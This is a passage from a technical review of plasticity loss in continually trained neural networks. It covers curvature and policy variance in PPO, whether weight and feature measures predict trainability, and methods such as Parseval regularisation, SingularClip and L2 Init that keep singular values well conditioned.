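Their evidence on sharpness is stronger. They trained the robot arm in simulation and reset σ to its starting value every 500 rounds, which changed σ suddenly but left the network's weights unchanged. Between resets, sharpness grew roughly as 1/σ², as predicted.

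They also tested whether σ could explain the loss of plasticity on Slippery Ant. Standard PPO eventually collapsed, while a version with weight decay and different Adam settings did not. When they made σ in standard PPO follow the values recorded from the second version, standard PPO performed about as well. They also tried letting σ shrink as usual while lowering the step size in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled at slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Excessive sharpness can therefore account for the collapse, but not for all of the failure to adapt.

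Part of that failure may come from too little exploration rather than from curvature. An agent with a small σ tries few new actions, so it may never discover what works after a change. In another test, the researchers locked one joint of the trained robot arm, and agents whose σ they reset to 1 learned to reach their targets within 100 further rounds, well ahead of the others. Exploration could also explain this result, because resetting σ both flattens the objective and gives the agent more varied experience, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. The advantage carried over to a real arm, although that comparison used only one trained policy per method.

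A small σ counts as drift if σ is included among the weights, since training moved it to a bad value. But the problem is better described as a property of the objective than as damage to the network, because a freshly initialised network with the same σ would have the same 1/σ² scaling, and resetting σ alone restores much of the agent's ability to learn. A probe task of fitting random targets under squared error would remove σ from the loss, and so could show whether the network's weights had also become harder to train.

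The distinction also affects how to interpret L2-ER's success on Slippery Ant, where the agent was also trained with PPO. Many implementations store σ as its logarithm. If weight decay applies to this logarithm, it pulls the logarithm towards zero and therefore σ towards 1. Some of the benefit may then have come from keeping the agent's behaviour random rather than from keeping its network well conditioned.

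## Do the measurements predict how well a network will train?

Weight norms, rank, inactive units, tangent kernels and curvature all tend to change as networks lose plasticity. A quantity that changes in this way may be a symptom, a predictor or a cause of the loss, and each needs different evidence:

- A symptom accompanies a fall in trainability. Establishing one requires measuring both over the same training runs.
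- A predictor lets researchers pick out the networks that will train well before they train them. It has to work on networks and tasks other than those that suggested it.
- A cause changes trainability when someone changes it and leaves everything else alone, so establishing one requires an intervention.

A measured property can predict how well a network will train without affecting the training. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent it. A property that does affect training may still predict it poorly. For example, larger weights slow learning in a normalised network, but when networks' step sizes differ a hundredfold, the weight norm poorly predicts which will learn fastest.

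### Correlations that change sign

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested four proposed causes of plasticity loss on 128 reinforcement-learning agents that responded to images. The agents differed in their optimisers, random seeds, images (MNIST or CIFAR-10) and rewards. Some were rewarded for naming an image's true label and others for naming a random label. In the hardest version, a correct answer led to an image from the next of the ten classes, and only a correct answer on the last class earned a reward. During training, the researchers recorded weight norm, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units, and used probe tasks to measure plasticity.

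Each of the four measures correlated positively with plasticity in one problem and negatively in another. The sign depended on the images for weight norm and weight rank, and on the rewards for feature rank and inactive units. For example, larger weight norms were associated with greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 but slightly less on MNIST. In many problems there was no correlation, and in the rest it was weak.

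A cause can correlate positively with its effect in one setting and negatively in another. Lyle and colleagues assume otherwise when they conclude that these measures do not capture causes. Suppose each unit of weight norm lowers plasticity by 1 point in every setting, while learning useful features increases the norm and separately adds c points of plasticity for each unit of that increase. Among agents that differ only in how much they have learned, plasticity changes by c − 1 points per unit of norm. If c is 0.5 on one set of images and 2 on another, the correlation is negative on the first and positive on the second, although each unit of norm does the same harm on both.

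Some causes also work only under certain conditions. Weight growth shrinks the effective step size in networks with normalisation layers, but in other networks it may saturate units, which then stops the growth. A sign change rules out the claim that one of these measures always drives loss of plasticity by itself, but it can't rule out a cause that depends on conditions. It also makes the measures hard to use as predictors, because nobody would know which sign to expect on a new problem.

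Overlap between the gradients of different inputs was a better guide in at least one case. Lyle and colleagues also trained agents on 57 Atari games, with three random seeds for each version of the agent. In the game Freeway, some runs reach the maximum score and others never improve. Every run that improved had developed fairly independent gradients, while every run that failed kept the strongly overlapping gradients it had started with, so the failed runs had not drifted into this state. The researchers leave open whether the overlap caused the failures or was a symptom of them. The Hessian's eigenvalues had no obvious relation to scores in any of the games.

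### Counterexamples from four activation functions

In the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues with shuffled MNIST labels, networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU lost plasticity, while those with tanh or no activation function did not at first. The researchers trained each network for 200 passes through the images per set of labels and averaged the results over 30 runs. A measure that fully explained the loss of plasticity would separate the first two kinds of network from the other two, but none of the usual measures did.

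| Measure | Expected warning sign | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight updates | Shrinks | Grew with leaky ReLU, which lost plasticity |
| Inactive units | Become more common | Did not explain the loss with leaky ReLU |
| Feature rank | Falls | Fell early on with tanh, which kept its plasticity |
| Weight norm | Grows | Levelled off with ReLU, which lost plasticity, and kept growing with no activation function, which did not |

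Networks can therefore lose plasticity without their updates shrinking or their weights continuing to grow, and they can keep it while feature rank falls or weights grow. But changing the activation function changes what a measure means. A network with no activation function has no units that can saturate or die, so large weights can't harm it by causing either. If weight growth is harmless in such a network, that is weak evidence that it is harmless in a tanh network.

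The tanh network eventually lost plasticity too, but the early fall in its feature rank would have been a poor warning, because the rank had settled by the time errors began to rise.

Lewandowski and colleagues then controlled feature rank directly by training a leaky ReLU network with a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values of its features. The rank stayed high, but the network still lost plasticity. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, rank and error rose together. This shows that high feature rank is not enough to preserve plasticity, and it is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the rank themselves. It doesn't show that low rank is harmless, since the network may have had another problem that the penalty didn't fix. The penalty also competes with fitting the labels, so it could have added some errors.

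Whether a measure seems to predict trainability also depends on how one scores learning. In an example from Lewandowski and colleagues, regularised networks started later tasks with higher error but finished every task with about the same error, so their average error during a task rose. A measure could easily track either final error or average error without tracking the other.

### A high rank and no progress

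Wang and colleagues ask whether existing measures can predict k-step gain, the share of the loss that k steps of gradient descent remove. They first prove that high rank does not guarantee any gain. The proof uses the regression problem described earlier, in which 98 of 100 inputs produce perpendicular features but the task depends on the other two, which activate no units.

The following example has this property. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden layer of at least 100 ReLU units. For each i from 1 to 98, hidden unit i has a weight of ½ from position i and −1 from every other position, so only the input with a 1 in position i activates it. The remaining hidden units have weights of −1 from every position.

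The feature matrix has 98 singular values of ½ and no others. Its effective rank is 98, and so is its 99% rank, because 97 equal values make up only 98.98% of the total. Since the output weights are all zero, the tangent kernel depends only on the features, and it has 98 eigenvalues of ¼. By all three measures, the network looks close to ideal.

But the network outputs 0 for every input. This is correct for the first 98, and the other two, with targets of 1 and −1, produce no gradient. The loss (half the mean squared error) therefore stays at 0.01 however long the network trains, and the k-step gain is zero for every k, step size and choice of batches.

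A count of dead units could reveal this failure. Wang and colleagues' guarantee that a random network learns the same task holds only if the network's width grows at least as the square of the number of inputs. If the stuck network had 10,000 hidden units, 9,902 of them would be dead. But no measure that ignores the labels can correctly predict training on every task, because a network starting from the same weights and inputs can learn some labels well and fail to learn others.

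In a second example, for classification, every input activates some units. With 100 inputs in two equal classes, the effective rank of the features is 98.6, but the one missing direction is the one that separates the classes. Each input produces a gradient, but the gradients sum to zero over the full dataset, so full-batch gradient descent is stuck. Random batches could upset this cancellation and let the network escape.

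### Optimization readiness

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that does use the labels. Let g be the gradient of the loss over the whole task, and let V be the average squared distance between g and the gradient of a random mini-batch. Then

strength = |g|² / loss

reliability = |g|² / (|g|² + V)

optimization readiness = strength × reliability

A small step of size α lowers the loss by about α|g|², so strength indicates what share of the loss a step can remove. Reliability accounts for noise, which makes the steps longer without improving their average direction. Longer steps do more harm on a curved loss surface.

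For example, if |g|² is 4, the loss is 2 and V is 12, then strength is 2, reliability is 0.25 and readiness is 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curvature never exceeds β and the step size is reliability/(2β), the expected gain from one step is at least readiness/(4β). With β equal to 10, the expected gain in the example is at least 1.25%. Without the noise, it would be at least 5%.

They tested this measure on networks that had trained on long sequences of tasks, either the regression problem with flipping input bits or Permuted MNIST. They saved each network after every five tasks, then compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run to see whether the one with the higher measurement also had the higher k-step gain on a separate task. Each regression run has 201 checkpoints and so 20,100 pairs. The table gives the fraction of pairs that each measure ranked correctly.

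| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| 99% rank of tangent kernel | 0.765 | 0.779 | not measured | not measured |
| 99% rank of Hessian | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Effective rank of features | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| 99% rank of features | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
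| Fraction of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

Readiness scored much higher than the other measurements on regression. On Permuted MNIST it beat effective rank by only 0.048 after one step and 0.026 after 100, so feature rank was a useful predictor there, despite the theorem. The fraction of active units did worse than chance, which may be partly because the scoring rule counts a tie between two measurements as an error. The rule also penalises the 99% rank of the features on regression, where each hidden layer has five units and the rank can take only a few values. But effective rank, which isn't limited to whole numbers, scored hardly any better, so ties explain little of the gap between the 99% rank and readiness.

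The success of readiness is less surprising than it appears, because the tests measured k-step gain using plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001. After one step this small, the gain is almost exactly 0.001 times the strength, so readiness nearly calculates the result it is supposed to predict. Even 100 such steps may not move the weights very far. Lyle and colleagues' probe tasks lasted 2,000 steps, and each task in Continual ImageNet lasted 3,000. It is unknown how well readiness would predict progress over that many steps.

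Another test scored parts of the formula separately. Wang and colleagues took the networks trained on Permuted MNIST and, without further training, ranked them by their one-step gain on shuffled clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Readiness put 97.1% of pairs in the correct order, strength alone 96.9%, and the squared length of the gradient 96.5%. Effective rank scored 88.9% and the fraction of active units 53.4%. Nearly all of the advantage therefore comes from measuring the gradient on the new task with its labels, while dividing by the loss and allowing for noise add little.

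Readiness needs labels, so it can't be used to predict problems before the new task arrives. It doesn't need many labels, though. On regression, it remained the most accurate measure even when Wang and colleagues computed it from ten examples. On Permuted MNIST, it was less accurate with small samples, and sometimes did worse than feature rank computed from all 10,000 examples.

Some Permuted MNIST checkpoints had high readiness but almost no gain. Wang and colleagues point out that their theorem's assumptions may not hold in these networks. One possible reason is curvature. The theorem uses a single curvature limit, β, for all weights, but real checkpoints can differ greatly in sharpness, which readiness doesn't measure. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of five units for regression and three layers of 100 for Permuted MNIST.

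In both settings, k-step gain rose quickly, then gradually declined. Wang and colleagues suggest that early tasks may help with similar later ones until the loss of plasticity outweighs the benefit. A measure that moves in only one direction during training, as weight norm often does, can't track both the rise and the fall.

### Gradient noise and unstable curvature

Baveja and colleagues argue that single measures fail because steps can become too large for two different reasons. They begin with pairs of networks in which a measure behaves similarly but the outcomes differ, all trained on random labels for MNIST:

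- Hessian rank stayed high both with weight decay and with a penalty that keeps the overall distribution of the weights close to its initial shape. Accuracy fell to about 10% with the first and stayed at about 65% with the second.
- Sharpness and weight norm grew in two leaky ReLU networks, whose slopes for negative inputs were 0.3 and 0.7. Only the second collapsed.
- Gradients shrank in a network that failed, but they shrank faster in one that kept learning.
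- The ratio of gradient size to weight size fell both in a leaky ReLU network, which lost trainability, and in a network with no activation function, which did not.

The researchers also tested unit-sign entropy, which is low when units are nearly always on or nearly always off. It stayed stable in a network that lost trainability and fell in one that remained more trainable. The results show that none of these measures is reliable by itself, but not how often each one fails, because the researchers chose these pairs as counterexamples and used three random seeds.

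The first reason for a step to be too large is gradient noise. If the curvature is at most L, the batch size is B and the gradients of single examples have variance σ², a step of size α lowers the loss on average when

α < (2/L) × |g|² / (|g|² + σ²/B)

The fraction on the right is the same as the reliability in optimization readiness. If |g|² is 1, σ² is 256 and B is 256, the fraction is ½, so noise halves the largest safe step. If |g|² falls to 0.01 and the noise stays the same, the fraction falls to about 0.01. The largest safe step is then about fifty times smaller, although the curvature hasn't changed.

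The second reason is that curvature may fluctuate. If the curvature in one direction is always 15, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by −0.5 each time, so the error shrinks quickly. If the curvature instead alternates between 1 and 29, which still averages 15, the same step size multiplies the error by 0.9 and then by −1.9, so the error grows by 71% every two steps. To measure this instability, Baveja and colleagues take the difference between the sharpness, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, and its recent average. They square the difference, divide it by that average, and call the result curvature volatility. Under weight decay, this volatility rose before accuracy fell.

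They combine both problems into a threshold for each layer by adding a volatility term to the gradient noise. The share of steps in which any layer exceeded its threshold matched the decline in accuracy better than noise or volatility alone. But they stretched the predicted curve to fit the range of the real one, so the match covers the timing and shape of the decline, not its size. The thresholds also leave out the factor 2/L, so these values aren't the actual largest safe steps.

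The automatic step-size control described earlier is a stronger test because it intervenes on the proposed cause. Lowering the step size whenever it exceeded the combined threshold let networks keep learning. It is less clear whether both parts of the threshold are necessary. With weight decay, using both worked best. With CReLU, an activation function that passes on the positive and negative parts of its input separately, using either part alone temporarily lowered accuracy but eventually gave higher accuracy than using both. With the penalty on the weight distribution, using only the volatility part did worse than no step-size control.

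Measurements of the whole network also mostly reflected the first layer, which often exceeded its threshold while later layers stayed within theirs. Adjusting each layer's step size separately gave clearly higher accuracy than adjusting all the step sizes together.

If this account is right, some weights that seem untrainable at one step size and batch size may train well with smaller steps or larger batches. No measure computed from the weights alone could then reliably predict how well a network will train.

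### Measures that use only the weights

Norms and stable rank are attractive partly because they can be computed from a weight matrix without any data. Some researchers have gone further and proposed judging a trained network's quality from its weights alone. One popular method fits a power law to the distribution of each weight matrix's squared singular values. An exponent between 2 and 6 is supposed to indicate a well-trained layer.

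Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) reject this approach in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They first argue that a layer's norm can't determine how well a network performs, because rescaling ReLU layers can make the norm as large or small as one likes without changing the network's function. This argument doesn't apply to the power-law exponent or stable rank, because both depend on the ratios between singular values, which this rescaling doesn't change.

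This objection is sound when norms are used to measure performance, because performance depends only on the function the network computes. Trainability also depends on which weights produce that function. In the two-weight network, for example, (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) give the same function, but the loss is about fifty times as sharp at (10, 0.1). A good measure of trainability should therefore change under some rescalings. Rescaling a layer never changes its stable rank, so the objection doesn't apply to stable rank, but for the same reason stable rank is unsuitable as a measure of trainability.

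For their second argument, they trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 ReLU units on MNIST, reaching an average accuracy of 96.8%. Then they replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with the same layer's initial weights or with new random ones. Restoring the initial weights in the third, fourth or fifth layer reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average, while new random weights in any layer reduced it to about 10%, which is chance level. The power-law exponents were similar in the two cases and had almost no correlation with accuracy, and stable rank and the norms were no better as predictors. In larger image and language models, where they tested random replacement more widely, some measures had weak or moderate correlations with accuracy, but the values for good and bad networks still overlapped.

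The MNIST result is expected, because the initial weights and the new ones are random draws from the same distribution, so no summary of a single matrix's singular values could distinguish them. The difference must lie in how well the layer works with the others, which had trained alongside a layer that started from the initial weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, −0.78, when they passed test images through the network and counted how often units were active in only one of the original and altered layers. But this comparison requires the original layer, so it measures how much the replacement changed the network and couldn't be used to rate an unfamiliar network.

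Only part of this argument applies to trainability. How layers fit together affects learning, because two layers can compound or cancel each other's stretching, and measures of separate matrices don't capture this. But the experiments tested accuracy immediately after the replacement, without further training. A network at chance level may still be easy to train, as a freshly initialised network can be.

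Another of their experiments comes closer to testing trainability. They created networks whose initial singular values ranged from all equal to dominated by a single one, then trained them on MNIST. Networks with initial exponents between 1 and 3, whose singular values were among the most unequal, failed to learn to classify test images. The others learned, including many with exponents far above the recommended range. The recommended range was therefore a poor guide, since networks in part of it failed, but very unequal singular values did predict trouble learning.

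Mason-Williams and colleagues also fixed every singular value at 1 and trained only the directions that each matrix stretches. The networks reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 97.5% when the singular values could change too. Training only the singular values gave 37%. A network can therefore learn well without the changes in norms and stable rank that normally accompany training. Because the fixed values were all equal, this experiment doesn't test whether unequal ones would have slowed learning.

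## What happens when weights are kept well conditioned

Researchers can test whether ill-conditioned weights cause loss of plasticity by keeping a network's weights well conditioned while it trains, then comparing it with an ordinary network. Better learning supports the drift hypothesis only if it comes from the better conditioning. Most methods that make singular values more equal also limit the size of the weights, revive dead units or change the effective step size, and any of these could explain an improvement. A method might also speed up learning on the first task, before the weights have had time to drift.

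### The Parseval penalty

Chung and colleagues used Parseval regularisation, a technique that earlier researchers had developed to protect networks against maliciously altered inputs. It adds a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W:

penalty = λ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, s is a positive constant, I is the identity matrix, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one unit, and each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two rows. The penalty is zero when all the rows are perpendicular to each other and each has a squared length of s.

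The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are the squared singular values of W. If W has no more rows than columns, the penalty is therefore λ times the sum of (σ² − s)² over the singular values σ, and it is zero only when they all equal √s. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. If s is 2, WWᵀ − sI has rows (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose squared entries sum to 50, which equals (9 − 2)² + (1 − 2)². Gradient descent on the penalty shrinks the 3 and enlarges the 1 until both reach √2.

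The penalty is better at preventing collapse than at reversing it, because the penalty's gradient with respect to a singular value σ is proportional to σ(σ² − s), which vanishes when σ is exactly zero. If two units have identical incoming weights, for instance, the penalty pushes both in the same direction and can't separate them.

### Performance on sequences of tasks

The main tests used MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Chung and colleagues chose 19 tasks that their ordinary agent could learn from fresh weights within a million steps. They drew 20 sequences of 10 different tasks from these and trained agents for a million steps on each task, without signalling when the task changed. With three random seeds per sequence, each method had 600 scores. Each score was the average success rate over the whole million steps, so both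 fast learning and good final performance raised it.

The experiments applied Parseval regularisation to every layer except the last, in both the network that chooses actions and the one that predicts rewards. They compared it with layer normalisation, shrink-and-perturb (which shrinks the weights and adds noise), and two penalties that keep weights close to their initial values or initial distribution. All of these could improve on the ordinary agent, but Parseval regularisation helped most.

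The penalty also gave the best results in three other settings. In two of them, a lunar lander and a four-legged robot faced changes in conditions such as gravity and wind. In the third, an agent had to reach a goal in a 15 × 15 grid of rooms, and the goal moved every 40,000 steps. Over 50 seeds, the agent with the penalty made progress on almost every goal, while the others often failed to reach theirs. Better exploration is unlikely to explain the improvement in the grid, because the reward depended on the distance to the goal and agents had little need to explore.

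The randomness of the agents' behaviour is also an unlikely explanation. A policy that becomes less random can sharpen the loss by itself, and the better agents on MetaWorld tended to behave more randomly. But when Chung and colleagues rewarded randomness directly, a small reward helped slightly at best and a large one was clearly harmful.

The improvement doesn't seem to depend on a particular architecture either. The penalty helped in narrower and wider networks and with all five activation functions tested, most of all with tanh. Widening the ordinary network did not help, so a shortage of units was probably not the problem.

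However, the 600 scores pool all ten positions in the sequence, so they alone can't show whether the decline over time was smaller or learning was faster on every task, including the first.

### What the penalty did to the weights

With the penalty, the stable rank of the weight matrices stayed close to its maximum and neuron weight similarity stayed near zero. In most other agents, stable rank fell and similarity rose, though similarity also stayed fairly low under the penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values. These measurements confirm that the first penalty worked as intended, but they are not independent evidence about trainability, because perpendicular rows of equal length have zero similarity and full stable rank by definition.

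The narrower spread of squared Jacobian entries is more informative because the Jacobian also depends on the last layer, which is not penalised. The average squared entry was higher with the penalty, but Chung and colleagues reasonably argue that the spread matters more, since a smaller step size can compensate for a high average.

Layer normalisation and shrink-and-perturb, which were tested for comparison, also improved performance, even though the networks' weight matrices lost most of their stable rank and their units became more alike. At least some of the benefit must therefore be possible without keeping the rows of each matrix perpendicular.

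Chung and colleagues tested the penalty's two effects separately to find out which was responsible for the improvement. In one version, they scaled every row to length 1 before computing the penalty, so it acted only on the angles between rows. In the other, they penalised only the lengths. Both versions beat the ordinary agent, but controlling the angles helped more than controlling the lengths, and the full penalty helped most.

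This is expected if the benefit comes from conditioning, because equal singular values require rows that are both perpendicular and equal in length. A matrix with perpendicular rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values of 10 and 1, and one with equal-length rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) has singular values of about 1.34 and 0.45. But the same results could come from two unrelated benefits. For example, different angles keep units diverse, while shorter weight vectors keep tanh units from saturating.

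The researchers also divided each layer's units into groups and applied the penalty only within groups. Using more groups loosened the constraint on angles, and performance got worse, so the benefit grew with the strength of the constraint.

### Large weights and low rank from the start

In the opposite experiment, Chung and colleagues gave fresh agents the suspected defects to see whether they would learn more slowly. They trained these agents separately on each of the 19 MetaWorld tasks, with five seeds per task.

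They first increased the scale of the initial weights from the usual √2 to as much as 8, which covered the range of weight norms they typically saw during training. This had little effect. They then lowered the rank of the initial matrices by projecting each unit's weights onto a random subspace and rescaling them to roughly their original length. Lowering the rank sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and an intermediate rank worked best.

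From these two results, the researchers conclude that large weights and low rank make a network hard to train only in combination with other aspects of training. They also suggest that high rank may matter more when it lasts throughout training than when only the starting weights have it.

The test of scale is weaker evidence against ill-conditioning than it first appears, because multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a constant leaves all its singular values equal. The agents that started at scale 8 therefore had large weights but well-conditioned matrices. The result is evidence against weight norm as a cause of trouble in these small tanh networks.

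The rank experiment changed the singular values, but it used a random subspace, which differs from one that training has selected. If a layer has 64 inputs and the subspace has 16 dimensions, the projection keeps on average a quarter of the squared length of any given input direction, so nearly every direction can still pass through the layer, but more weakly. Training could instead preserve the directions needed for earlier tasks and almost remove those needed for the next task.

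Kastner and colleagues slowed learning by initialising weights with very unequal singular values, but they counted the steps needed to fit every training image, a more sensitive measure than an agent's success over a million steps. The logarithmic delay in their theory also suggests that poor conditioning might slow an agent's early learning without changing its score much.

The drift hypothesis is harder to test if a property is harmful only when training produces it. If low rank does harm when it comes from training but not when it is random, the harm must depend on something rank doesn't measure, such as which directions are missing. A stronger experiment would start from trained weights and repair only the singular values.

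### Repairing the singular values of trained networks

Kastner and colleagues keep weights well conditioned with SingularClip. At regular intervals, it raises every singular value below 1/c to 1/c and lowers every one above c to c, without changing the directions that the matrix stretches. With c = 2, for example, singular values of 8, 1 and 0.1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the condition number falls from 80 to 4. No other matrix with singular values in the permitted range is closer to the original in Frobenius norm, so clipping keeps as much as possible of what the network has learned.

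Their experiments covered Permuted MNIST, Continual ImageNet, and random labels for three sets of images. They ran each sequence 30 times, with 100 tasks per sequence, or 500 for Continual ImageNet. They clipped the weights after every task with c = 2 and scored the networks by average training accuracy during each task. SingularClip did better than all six alternatives, which included shrink-and-perturb and complete resets. Resets did worst where a single task was too short for a fresh network to learn. The tasks with random labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 lasted only 40 steps each, so even a brief delay in learning would lower the score considerably.

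Clipping at one end only helps to separate the effects of size and conditioning. Take a matrix with singular values of 8 and 0.1 and a condition number of 80:

| Clipping with c = 2 | Singular values | Condition number | Effect in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise small values only | 8 and 0.5 | 16 | About the same as no clipping |
| Lower large values only | 2 and 0.1 | 20 | Strong improvement |
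| Both | 2 and 0.5 | 4 | Best |

In this example, either kind of one-sided clipping improves the condition number by a similar factor. In the experiments, however, only lowering the large values helped on its own, which suggests that conditioning is not all that matters. Kastner and colleagues attribute this to normalised networks taking smaller effective steps as their weights grow. Conditioning still seems to matter, since raising the small values brought a further gain once the large ones were limited.

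SingularClip did not help every reinforcement-learning agent. Kastner and colleagues tested it on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores its experience and reuses it for training. They clipped with c = 4 every 200,000 steps and varied the number of updates per step, because more updates usually cause a greater loss of plasticity. At one update per step, plain SAC beat both SingularClip and periodic resets, and the agent did better the less they clipped. At eight updates per step, c = 4 was about the best setting. Clipping therefore disrupts a network that is still learning well, and is worthwhile only when the loss of plasticity is large enough.

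SingularClip beat resets at one, four and eight updates per step. The gap was largest on a task in which a simulated humanoid must stand up. Agents need about 400,000 steps to earn any reward on this task, so an agent whose weights were all reset every 200,000 steps never earned any. The SingularClip agent learned the task and outperformed plain SAC.

*FIRE* goes further by setting all the singular values of a matrix equal in one operation. In experiments on three Atari games, every method started from the same trained network and stored experience, and changed the weights once, halfway through training. Equalising the singular values worked better than shrink-and-perturb in all three games. It also beat a full reset in one game and did about as well in the other two. Because all the agents had the same history, the differences must come from what each method did to the weights. But equalising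 the singular values also changes the overall size of the weights, so better conditioning may not account for the whole benefit.

### Controlling the largest singular value or all of them

Several methods constrain the singular values only partly, so a matrix can satisfy the constraint and still be poorly conditioned. Spectral regularisation, which Lewandowski and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises departures of the largest singular value from 1, but a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.01 incurs no penalty. Rescaling a matrix to its initial Frobenius norm fixes the average squared singular value. If that average is 1, the matrix can still have singular values of about 1.41 and 0.1.

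Rosseau and colleagues compared both methods with AdamO, a version of Adam that pulls every singular value towards 1. AdamO uses the Parseval penalty with s = 1 but keeps the penalty's gradient out of Adam's running averages, so that it doesn't alter how Adam rescales the gradients from the task. On both rearranged CIFAR-10 pixels and random labels, networks learned better with AdamO than with the partial methods. The advantage was smaller on shuffled CIFAR-100 labels, where most methods did well.

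SingularClip also beat spectral regularisation and the fixed norm, so two groups have found that controlling all the singular values works better. However, both groups were testing their own method against other people's.

Some of AdamO's success could also come from its effect on dead ReLU units. A dead unit gets no gradient from the task, but the penalty acts directly on its incoming weights. When the weights of active units change, the penalty pushes the dead unit's weights to stay perpendicular to them, which may make the unit respond to some inputs again. Rosseau and colleagues found that the method reduced the build-up of dormant units and sometimes reversed it.

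Equalising the singular values of each update, as the optimiser Muon does, is not enough to keep weights well conditioned. On Continual ImageNet, Kastner and colleagues found that condition numbers still grew under Muon, though more slowly than under Adam, and that adding SingularClip improved accuracy. They attribute the growth to numerical error and say that exact equalisation would not cause it. But an update whose singular values are exactly equal can still make those of the weight matrix unequal. For example, subtracting half of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) from the identity leaves singular values of 0.5 and 1.5.

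### Layer normalisation with L2 regularisation

Networks can also keep learning under methods that don't try to equalise singular values. Lyle and colleagues (2024) argue that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss, including weight growth, shifts in the inputs to activation functions, and targets with a large average. Blocking one mechanism doesn't stop the others, so the researchers looked for the best remedy for each and combined them.

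Layer normalisation combined with L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, worked best and prevented loss of plasticity in all the classification problems tested. In one set of experiments, three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 for 1.5 million steps, with new random labels every 75,000 steps. With an L2 penalty of only 0.00001, accuracy tended to improve over the 20 tasks. The combination also helped on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the location changed every 2,000 steps.

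Lyle and colleagues also tested more direct ways of improving the loss surface: a penalty on the size of the gradient, an optimiser that takes account of curvature, and a penalty that keeps part of the network's features close to their initial values. All these networks had layer normalisation but no L2 regularisation. Some of the methods did better by the end of training on some problems, but none consistently beat the combination of layer normalisation and L2 regularisation.

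This result is some evidence against the view that unequal singular values are the main problem. A step on the L2 penalty multiplies the whole matrix by a number slightly below 1, so it doesn't change the condition number, and layer normalisation doesn't act on the weights. The combination might still improve the conditioning of the network as a whole, for instance by preventing units from saturating. But the result shows that a network can remain trainable without direct control over the spread of its singular values.

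Even with layer normalisation, an agent lost plasticity when a discount factor of 0.99 made its average target large. Lyle and colleagues then had the network assign probabilities to a grid of possible values instead of predicting a single number. With a grid of whole numbers, for example, a target of 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. This appeared to eliminate the problem, probably because the network no longer needed very large features to represent large values.

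L2 regularisation is also less suitable for reinforcement learning. In Atari agents it interfered with learning, while layer normalisation alone modestly improved results across 57 games.

### Returning towards the initial weights

If a network starts with good weights and drifts away from them, an obvious remedy is to pull it back. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, propose L2 Init, which penalises the squared distance between the current weights and the initial ones:

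loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Ordinary L2 regularisation pulls weights that the task doesn't need towards zero, whereas L2 Init pulls them back towards their random starting values. Under L2 Init, an unused unit therefore gradually returns to its initial state. "Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization" reports that L2 Init prevented loss of plasticity more consistently than earlier methods across several kinds of changing task.

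A related penalty preserves the distribution of the initial weights but lets each weight move away from its own starting value. Preserving the distribution doesn't guarantee good conditioning. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains the same four numbers as the one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the first has two singular values of 1 and the second has singular values of √2 and 0.

Shrink-and-perturb moves the weights towards a random network in a different way. In the version that *FIRE* tests, the weights change when new data arrive:

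new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights + λ × initial weights

Chung and colleagues use a gentler version that shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little of a freshly initialised network at every step.

As with L2 regularisation, the shrinking leaves the condition number unchanged, but the random part restores the weak directions. Suppose a trained matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.001, and the initial matrix had singular values of 1 in the same two directions. With λ = 0.8, the new singular values are 2.8 and about 0.8, so the condition number falls from 10,000 to 3.5. Real initial weights wouldn't line up exactly with the trained ones, but they would still fill in directions that training had flattened.

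The network loses some of what it has learned in exchange for this improvement, since λ = 0.8 keeps only 20% of the old weights. In the experiments reported in *FIRE*, equalising the singular values moved the weights less than shrink-and-perturb did, yet left the loss on the upcoming data less sharp than shrink-and-perturb did. This supports the idea that the singular values are a good target for repair.

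Pulling weights back gradually may also be too slow or too weak for some units. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* analyses a single ReLU unit whose targets change in the worst possible way. In this setting, methods that add a penalty can fail to learn the target, but an idealised method learns it by resetting the unit when the unit stops responding.

### The cost of constraining the weights

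A network with orthogonal weights can't represent functions that change quickly. With s = 2, each layer under the Parseval penalty multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most √2, and tanh never increases it. So after two layers, inputs that differ by 0.01 produce features that differ by at most 0.02. Chung and colleagues left the last layer unconstrained for this reason, but found the network was still too restricted.

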